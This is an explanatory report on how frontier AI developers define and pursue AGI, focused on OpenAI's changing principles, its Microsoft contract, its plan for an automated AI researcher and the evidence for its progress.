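# Competition among frontier AI developers and the choices that follow from pursuing AGI

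## What the developers say they are building

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several companies say they aim to build it, though they define it differently, and they compete for researchers, chips and customers, and to build the best model. Companies that train models at or near the highest capability available are called frontier developers, or labs. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and Elon Musk's xAI. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the Chinese company DeepSeek have similar ambitions but are smaller and sell much less.

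The goal of building AGI might determine what a company studies, whom it hires and which projects it abandons. Or executives might attach that label to choices they made for money or to copy a competitor. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how the technology works and what each company has committed to.

### How developers build a frontier model

Frontier models are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training means finding good values for those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the network text, the network predicts each next fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. After trillions of fragments, the model can reproduce a good deal of grammar, fact and programming.

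Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes next. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a human judge scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. DeepMind made its name with this method. According to Google DeepMind's website, its DQN program learned to play 49 Atari games from raw screen pixels and an instruction to maximise the score. Developers now apply RL to language models, often with mathematics problems and programming tasks, because a computer can check the answers.

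Both stages use compute, the field's word for the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI. Scaling, the strategy of improving models mainly by training them with more compute and data, has made compute one of a developer's scarcest resources. This gives developers a practical reason to focus. A chip that is answering a customer's question cannot train a model or run an experiment at the same time, so every additional product or line of research takes hardware away from other uses.

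Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. One way developers might reach it is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. If each generation does that research better than the last, progress could speed up without more human researchers. RSI can begin before AGI, and its early stages already have. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that its models produce "a large and growing share of our code" and "increasingly perform our research". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes this passage among the risks Anthropic disclosed to investors.

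### What counts as AGI

The term "AGI" is older than any of these companies. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper for systems that rival the human brain and can be used in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives this history.

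The most consequential definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, by Dragan, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), defines it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". OpenAI's definition requires a system to outperform people in the labour market while working largely on its own. Dragan and colleagues require only that it match people, and they treat the capacity to act independently as something a developer might add to AGI. A system that reasoned as well as an expert but needed a person to direct each step could meet DeepMind's definition but not OpenAI's.

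Burnell and colleagues also propose a way to measure AGI. They divide cognition into ten faculties, eight of them basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic ones. Evaluators would give the same unpublished tasks to an AI system and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then record the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues don't set a threshold for AGI, and they report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. As of March 2026, DeepMind had designed the method but had few results from it.

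*A Definition of AGI*, a paper from outside the companies, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten domains. It scores OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, though newer models have since overtaken both.

How a company defines AGI influences, but does not dictate, which research it can call a distraction. If AGI means doing economically valuable work, a coding assistant that businesses pay for is a reasonable measure of progress, and a weather model looks peripheral. If AGI means matching people across ten faculties, a research director can defend work on vision, memory or simulated worlds as progress toward it.

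### The goals side by side

Anthropic avoids the term AGI in its mission, which is to ensure "that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". The phrase comes from *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the company describes the character it wants its model to have. Google DeepMind's mission, as given in *Finding humour in AI*, a page on its website, is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Elsewhere on the site, the company describes AGI as what AI will ultimately become.

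Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, prefers "personal superintelligence". In a July 2025 letter quoted by Windows Central, he contrasted this with the view of others in the industry that superintelligence should be "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work". Fox Business reported a 14-page letter in 2026 with the same theme (*Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*). The Next Web summarised that letter's core promise as a capable personal agent for everyone (*Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test*).

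| Organisation | Stated goal | How it defines the goal | Funding | Main research bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | Investors, including Microsoft and Amazon; subscriptions and business customers | An AI system that can do AI research largely on its own, by March 2028 |
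| Google DeepMind | Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, with AGI as the eventual aim | AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks | Google, its owner | Gemini, alongside simulated worlds, biology, weather and other lines |
| Anthropic | See the world safely through the transition to transformative AI | By AI's effect on the world; its mission line sets no test | Investors, including Microsoft and Amazon; sales, mainly to businesses | Building frontier models and doing safety research on them |
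| Meta | Personal superintelligence for everyone | A capable agent that serves each person's own aims | Meta's advertising business | A new superintelligence unit, with researchers hired from rivals |
| xAI | Understand the universe | Its mission line names no level of ability | Investors; SpaceX, its owner since February 2026 | Fast scaling on very large clusters of chips |
| Safe Superintelligence | A safe superintelligence, as its one goal and one product | Its founding statement of 2024 gives no definition | Venture investors | Work on safety and capability together, with nothing to sell in the meantime |
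| DeepSeek | "Unravel the mystery of AGI" | Its mission line gives no definition | Began with money from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund | Model designs that get more out of limited compute |

Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind give a definition of their goal that an outsider could try to apply. No observer could tell whether any of the other developers had succeeded, which leaves their leaders free to decide what serves the goal.

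The developers' funding matters as much as their goals. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of older businesses, but only within limits. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, had dropped 91% to $784 million in the quarter whose results it announced at the end of July. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to draw on. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand.

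### OpenAI's Charter and "Our Principles"

OpenAI was still a non-profit when it issued the Charter. Its stated mission is that AGI benefits everyone, and building AGI first is at most a means to that end. OpenAI added that it would "also consider our mission fulfilled" if its work helped others achieve this outcome.

OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Case-by-case agreements would set the details, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. A later OpenAI post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, repeated the promise and presented it, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as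 a way to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome.

OpenAI's commitment to give way to a value-aligned rival that is close to building AGI is striking because it would apply when OpenAI would have the most to lose by yielding. It is also weak, because the Charter contains no procedure for deciding whether a rival is value-aligned or how close it is, which leaves OpenAI to judge its own competitors. Under the Charter's next heading, "Technical leadership", OpenAI also holds that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. The two clauses are consistent in principle, since OpenAI could compete until a careful rival is about to win and then give way. But a company that has competed for years will have investors, employees and customers who stand to lose if it does.

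On 26 April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). It keeps the mission sentence, a commitment to technical safety work and the Charter's concern about concentrated power, which becomes the first of five principles, democratisation. The other four are empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *Our principles* omits the definition of AGI and the Charter's statement that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The abbreviation AGI occurs twelve times in the Charter and twice in the 2026 text, which is longer.

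Altman also leaves out the Charter's promise to stop competing and start assisting. Instead, he expects "periods" in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety or societal problems "before proceeding further". He describes several parties holding back together, rather than one company doing so alone as in the Charter, and he doesn't say what would trigger this.

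Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the Charter, including the promise to step aside, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But a rival would be unwise to rely on a promise that the chief executive left out of a list of "the principles that guide our work".

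Altman also uses the new principles to explain OpenAI's spending. He says the company is "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" because it believes in universal prosperity. The Decoder, in *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, observed that the principles also serve to justify OpenAI's more unusual business moves. This is a reason to be cautious about treating any company's mission statement as evidence of its motives. A principle broad enough to justify buying more data centres, lowering costs and building more products would have justified most other plans as well.

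The change in vocabulary had begun earlier. TechRadar's *'We will learn quickly and course-correct'* contrasted the new text with a post from eleven months earlier in which Altman declared "the takeoff has started". In August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then named a nearer target, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" at that point. OpenAI set out three goals in June 2026.

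### The clause that tied Microsoft's rights to AGI

For almost seven years, the term "AGI" also had legal force. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI explained that the obvious way to pay for compute was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the successive wordings of the arrangement. Microsoft could profit from the technology developed on the way to AGI, but its commercial rights to the technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, which would be governed by OpenAI's mission.

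A contract of this sort needs a test for AGI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (Techyes, 2026) reports that the 2019 agreement, which became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, used the Charter's definition almost word for word. A 2023 agreement added a financial test, according to documents described by The Information in December 2024 and cited by Willison. Under that test, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

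Under its agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early (Fortune, 2025). The worry was reasonable, because the agreement gave OpenAI a motive to declare AGI early and Microsoft a motive never to accept that it had been reached, regardless of what the systems could do.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced new terms that removed much of the pressure (OpenAI, 2025). An independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI came first. But OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft would still end once the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came sooner. Microsoft could now also pursue AGI by itself, and it held about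 27% of OpenAI. In February 2026, the two companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again two months later. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, the day after "Our Principles" appeared, Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone. This is clearly right for the revenue share, since declaring AGI could no longer change the payments. The announcement does not address the research methods or mention AGI by name.

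So OpenAI no longer has an evident contractual reason to claim, or avoid claiming, that it has achieved AGI. If the goal still shapes the company's decisions, it must do so through what its leaders believe about research and through its use in recruiting staff and persuading investors.

In August 2026, Siegler noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had said publicly that they were comfortable with others leading at the frontier. Both companies have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic. They also continue to build their own models, though less vigorously than the leaders, and aim to route each customer's request to whichever model suits it at the price. They are not fully comparable to the leaders, because a company that owns part of the likely winners has less reason to worry about losing. But their position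 suggests that money and data centres do not by themselves oblige a company to race for AGI.

### What a single goal would explain

Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on*, a page on the company's purpose and values, describes what a single goal is supposed to do for an organisation. A shared mission lets people act swiftly together "rather than being pulled in multiple directions by competing goals", and it is "the final arbiter in our decisions". Managers can then compare projects that otherwise have no common measure, such as a video generator and a robotics group, by asking which brings the goal nearer, and reject useful work that does not.

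Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a stated public purpose. The purpose that Anthropic's values page treats as the final arbiter is therefore one of three considerations for its directors.

A single goal also doesn't require narrow research. DeepMind set out in 2010 to build general AI systems, and has since worked on Atari games, Go, protein structures, weather forecasting and the control of plasma in fusion reactors. Google DeepMind calls itself "a single, focused team" on the same page that lists this work. A goal narrows a research programme only when the people in charge also hold a belief about how to reach it, for instance that scaling language models will suffice. When a company that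 pursues AGI drops projects, then, the goal is at best half of the explanation, and there are three other possible explanations that don't depend on it.

One explanation is revenue, since a developer with Anthropic's commitments has good reason to drop what does not sell. If revenue drives the choice, the developer would keep projects that earn well even when they have no bearing on AGI, and drop promising research that has no customers.

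Scarce compute would produce a different pattern of cuts. The company would cut whatever uses the most chips, even if it was popular, keep small teams that need little hardware, and resume the cancelled projects when new data centres opened.

A company shows that it is imitating a rival when it takes up a product soon after the rival has succeeded with it, despite little earlier interest. According to Siegler, Google was unprepared when the race began, recovered to lead by some measures, and had fallen behind again by the summer of 2026. Executives in that position are strongly tempted to copy whatever is working elsewhere.

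Evidence for the AGI goal would have to conflict with these other explanations. For example, a company might give up income, or keep assigning chips to a project that no customer wants, for a reason its leaders had stated beforehand. Coding tools are hard to interpret because they fit every explanation. Businesses pay for them, rivals sell them, and a model that writes good code can help build its successor. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement (RSI), as the core business plan in Anthropic's filing, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. For leaders who believe that, the same work leads to both AGI and revenue, so an outsider can learn very little from their focus on coding about which of the two they were after.

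## OpenAI's research plan: from scaling to an automated AI researcher

Around 2017, OpenAI "deeply internalized" that computing power drives progress in machine intelligence, its chief scientist writes in the essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, September 2026). Several of its projects had kept improving as researchers gave them more compute. OpenAI then sought far more compute than it had planned to use, and "increasingly oriented our research around a small number of very scalable directions". Pachocki says the company saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence what AGI does to the world. This was OpenAI's first big decision about research, and the company made it before it had anything to sell, so revenue is a poor explanation for it.

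The case for narrowing a lab's research depends on a belief about ideas as well as one about compute. Pachocki grants that researchers have found new algorithms since 2017, but he sees them "largely as discoveries along the path of scaling", because meaningful improvements tend to come where compute is plentiful. If he is right, a lab gains little from a dozen small teams that each try something different on a few chips, and does better to put most of its chips behind two or three methods that keep improving with more hardware. Someone who wanted AGI just as badly but thought it still required a new idea could spread the chips around.

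### Games, robots and language after 2017

In a footnote, Pachocki names the projects behind this conclusion: self-play, in which a program learns by competing against copies of itself; robotics; and training recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, to model language. He calls the language project the most notable in retrospect.

OpenAI kept working on all of them for some time. Its main self-play project, which Pachocki helped lead, was OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks that played the online battle game Dota 2. The networks played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months, and in April 2019 they beat the reigning world champions. OpenAI then retired them from competition. The robotics team used the same reinforcement learning code to train a simulated hand, then transferred what it had learned to a real one. In October 2019 the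 real hand solved a Rubik's Cube, though it failed on most of the hardest scrambles.

By 2021 OpenAI's robotics team no longer existed. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who ran it, gave his reasons in a podcast interview, *What could make AI conscious?*. He said that progress came fastest where data was plentiful, and that robots couldn't supply enough of it. He still believed in the team's approach and thought a company with a robotics mission would have continued, but he said some components were missing for building AGI. Later that year, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Wojciech Zaremba*, the host introduced him as the head of OpenAI's language and code-generation teams.

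Language was at first the least spectacular of these projects. In 2017 OpenAI trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that one of its units tracked whether a review was favourable, although nobody had labelled the reviews. The GPT models came next. GPT-3, from 2020, was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network, and performance kept improving with size when many researchers had expected the gains to shrink.

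Pachocki's account fits what OpenAI did, but the company took longer to narrow its focus to language than a reader of his essay might assume. A belief in compute justified the Dota team, the robot hand and GPT equally well, since all of them improved with scale. OpenAI chose language because the internet had already supplied the data. Zaremba's remark about a robotics company is also fairly direct evidence that the AGI goal mattered, because he closed a group whose work he still believed in and gave that goal as the reason. But he was speaking with hindsight, and OpenAI had begun selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, so the commercial promise of language was also visible by then.

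OpenAI stopped its earlier work on games and robots but kept using reinforcement learning, the technique it had applied to both. In mid-2023, a project called RLSlow used it to teach pretrained language models to write out a chain of thought before answering. Pachocki recalls that when he and a colleague saw the first results, they accepted that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetimes. The reasoning models that OpenAI has sold since 2024 came from this work. OpenAI also returned to robotics, and began hiring for a new team in January 2025.

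### An intern by 2026, a researcher by 2028

In October 2025 Altman and Pachocki announced that they wanted to develop the reasoning models into a system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026 and, by March 2028, a fully autonomous AI researcher that could run its own projects (The Decoder, *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*). Pachocki said the plan relied on more scaling, especially of "in-context compute", the processing a model does while it works on a problem. Altman said at the same event that OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure, enough for roughly 30 gigawatts of computing capacity.

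Altman's wording was more tentative than the roadmap. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, he called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have the intern on time and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He also called these aims the "core thrust of our research program". *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported in March that the goal had become the company's "North Star", and that OpenAI was combining its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) to reach it. Pachocki described the result as "a whole research lab in a data center".

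*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), published on 8 June 2026, made the automated researcher the first of OpenAI's three goals. The second is to accelerate the economy through faster scientific progress and higher productivity while sharing the gains widely, and the third is to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. Altman and Pachocki divide OpenAI's history into a research phase, a phase in which it became a product company, and a third phase, just beginning, in which it must make advanced AI abundant and affordable. They call frontier capability "only part of the job" and consider turning it into useful tools the bigger task. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* gives the plan's title as "Built to benefit everyone".

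These goals are so broad that a manager could defend nearly any product as a contribution to the economy or to someone's personal AGI. Pachocki's September essay repeats the three goals but is more informative, because he says the first is "by far the most urgent".

Altman and Pachocki also loosened the 2028 target in June. They wrote that by March of that year AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research "in tandem" with its human staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* interpreted this as a retreat from full autonomy and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. In September OpenAI again promised an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but one that works under human supervision. A fully autonomous researcher would be hard to fake, but the looser target is difficult to check because OpenAI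 could already meet it, depending on what counts as significant.

Pachocki defends the plan with the same reasoning he gives for 2017. He calls automated research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute", and says OpenAI focuses on recursive self-improvement (RSI) because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research moving forward". This argument is about competition as well as AGI, and it would be much weaker if no other lab were going to automate its research. Pachocki stresses that he isn't recommending that the field speed up, and in the same essay he says he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

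His other argument concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend and to keep acting on human values. Alignment is a research problem, so a system that automates research could work on it, and Altman and Pachocki think they will need such help to make enough progress. The difficulty is timing, because the same system would also speed up the research that makes models more capable, and OpenAI concedes that it doesn't know how to get safely to full RSI with aligned systems. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, also found circular reasoning in Pachocki's essay, since his strongest reason for quickly training smarter models is the need to defend against other AI. The argument is more troubling because it is circular only for the industry as a whole, and a single lab that expects its rivals to go ahead can accept it without contradiction.

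### Mathematics as a lower priority

Pachocki writes that current training methods improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to score, so OpenAI has to decide which skills to push. Mathematics is one of the easier abilities to measure. He believes the company could make its models better at mathematics research "with additional focus", but it puts RSI and automated alignment research first because it considers them more urgent.

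A statement like this can help distinguish the AGI goal from rival explanations because it is about something OpenAI could have had. Famous mathematical problems would attract a lab that wanted publicity or that copied whatever success a competitor had last announced. Revenue is harder to rule out as a motive, since mathematicians are a small market and work on RSI also improves the coding tools that OpenAI sells.

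The sacrifice also looks small in hindsight. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarises the company's account that one of its models had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics by late November. OpenAI had chosen not to make a special effort in mathematics and made large advances anyway, as someone who believed in a few scalable methods would have predicted. Other lines of work may not fare as well. Jerry Tworek, who had led work on reasoning models, left OpenAI in January 2026 to pursue research he said was hard to do there.

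### How OpenAI measured its research intern

On 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), the company announced that "according to our measurements" it had met the first target. It defines a research intern as a system that handles clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that "would take a skilled researcher a few days". Heaven had already reported the few-days standard in March, so OpenAI didn't invent it for this announcement. But the other conditions are lenient, because the intern doesn't need to find its own problem or finish the work without help.

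Most of the evidence is about how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, which are models that write and run programs over many steps. At the start of 2026, the median researcher used them modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference (running trained models) a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. These figures are based on the API prices OpenAI charges outside developers, so the company's own cost is probably lower.

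The figure that attracted most attention was 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. To calculate it, OpenAI added up the time that agents spent running across its research organisation and divided by eight-hour days. Until June 2026, the agents' total had been smaller than that of human labour. Kahn described the new figure as more than three days of "research output" per human day, but OpenAI had counted running time. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautioned that the figure may sound like several additional researchers. A ratio of 3.1 equals just under 25 agent-hours per human workday, nearly all of which one agent running around the clock could supply. The ratio would be the same whether that agent was solving a hard problem or repeating a failed experiment.

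Uneven spending is another reason to treat the average of 3.1 with caution. If the heaviest tenth of users each consume at least eleven times as much as the median user, a minority of users probably accounts for much of that average. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure, and its data cover most but not all agent use.

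Some of OpenAI's other measures track research work more directly. In August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, although the company notes that its compute supply also grew substantially over that time. Researchers posted less in an internal channel where they ask other teams for technical help. Attendance declined at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that ranges from deciding what to study to communicating the findings. Output in every category grew between January and August, notably in technical help and monitoring running experiments, but high-level planning remained a minimal share.

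OpenAI came closest to testing its definition in a study of whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It used an automated classifier to judge from session records whether each task had succeeded and to estimate how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

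That last figure limits the claim in two ways. Four to eight hours is at most one working day, well short of the few days in the definition. And when a person has stepped in, the success rate doesn't show how much of the success is due to the agent. An intervention could be anything from correcting a file name to noticing that the whole experiment tests the wrong thing. Leaving out uncertain outcomes may also inflate the success rate, if agents do worst on the tasks whose results are hardest to judge.

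Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI set the target, wrote the definition, collected the data and announced the result. The company was fairly candid about the weaknesses. It wrote that the amount of code its teams produce is easy to count but hard to interpret, and that the overall pace of progress probably won't match these metrics. As agents take over the tasks that are easiest to automate, people spend more of their time on the remaining ones, which then limit the overall pace. A team that writes code four times faster but waits just as long for chips may finish only a little sooner. The agents are probably still useful, since busy researchers wouldn't keep using tools that wasted their time. The evidence supports the claim that agents do a good deal of supervised technical work, but their effect on research progress remains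 unknown.

Later data from OpenAI suggest slower progress than benchmarks do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task horizons, which measure how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete at a given success rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, is known for measuring these horizons on benchmark tasks. Naam calculated that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI found on its own internal research work, and 41 times longer than Google's equivalent. OpenAI's internal horizon grew between June and October, but much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and the gap is a reason not to treat the intern announcement as evidence of smooth progress towards March 2028.

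Outside evaluators would help, within limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even an evaluator who sees the internal data can struggle to estimate how much research has sped up.

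### A sharp fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss comes nearer to measuring what the research produces. It records how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to the fourth. Do this for every fragment of a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

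loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of fragments and p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. Researchers also call the result log-perplexity. A lower score is better, and a model that predicted every fragment with certainty would score zero.

OpenAI published its record on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), its chief scientist acknowledged that the numbers would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position, but argued that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. The test text was OpenAI code that the company had kept out of training. Reversing the logarithm converts the scores listed on overfeed.news into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct next fragment.

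| Point on OpenAI's scale | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct fragment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began the groundbreaking mathematics results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The steps look small, but a program consists of many fragments in a row, and slight improvements on each one multiply.

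Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which plots the models' loss by release date and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

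However, the earlier rate is an unusual baseline, because the factor of seven compares a burst of progress in pretraining with a long stall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to fall steeply only with GPT-5.3. During those years, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining.

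There are doubts about the measurement too. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz himself thinks this unlikely. He also reports that OpenAI admits its set of test code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments, and scores on different fragments aren't directly comparable. That change could distort the early part of the curve, but it came in 2024, too early to have caused a break in 2026.

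A fall in loss is also not the same as a rise in overall ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss broke from its trend, but two composite indices of capability show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

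The new agents are unlikely to have started the acceleration, so it is probably not an early result of OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher. The acceleration began in February 2026, and OpenAI must have developed the models that came out on either side of that date even earlier. Its median researcher was then using agents only modestly, and agents did not log more hours than people until June. Agents may have contributed to the models that came out in the autumn.

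The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform* and faults METR for omitting it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had fixed its problems, it could apply the accumulated improvements together and train on compute it had been unable to use well. gw thinks any claim about AI-driven acceleration has to explain the evidence better than this hypothesis does. If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has worked through its backlog of improvements. If agents are now doing research that matters, the fall should continue into 2027, when Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable.

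## OpenAI closes its side projects, December 2025 to April 2026

OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher depends on chips that its products also use, and in autumn 2025 the company had an unusual number of products. In September it launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos, and Instant Checkout, which let people buy goods inside ChatGPT. In October it added a web browser, Atlas. It was also planning a jobs platform and designing devices with Jony Ive, who had led the design of the iPhone. *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* (Rumage, 2026) counted nine such ventures by the following April.

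That October, Altman defended Sora by linking it to AGI in *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview with two partners at the venture capital firm a16z. He conceded that Sora didn't look relevant to AGI, but bet that "really great world models" would matter more to AGI than people think. A world model is an AI system that predicts how things move and interact, which a video generator has to learn to do to some degree. He added that OpenAI wouldn't devote much of its compute to Sora, and that when chips ran short, the company "almost always" gave them to research before products because "we're here to build AGI".

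Five months later Altman closed Sora and gave the pursuit of AGI as a reason, as he had when launching the app. That goal can't explain the reversal unless something else changed in between.

### The code red of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and its strong test results alarmed OpenAI. In a memo to staff on 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Google's chief executive had declared a code red over ChatGPT three years earlier (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). ChatGPT was still well ahead, with 800 million weekly users to Gemini's 650 million monthly users.

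Altman wanted better personalisation, image generation, speed and reliability, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025). To free staff for this work, he postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and Pulse, a personal assistant.

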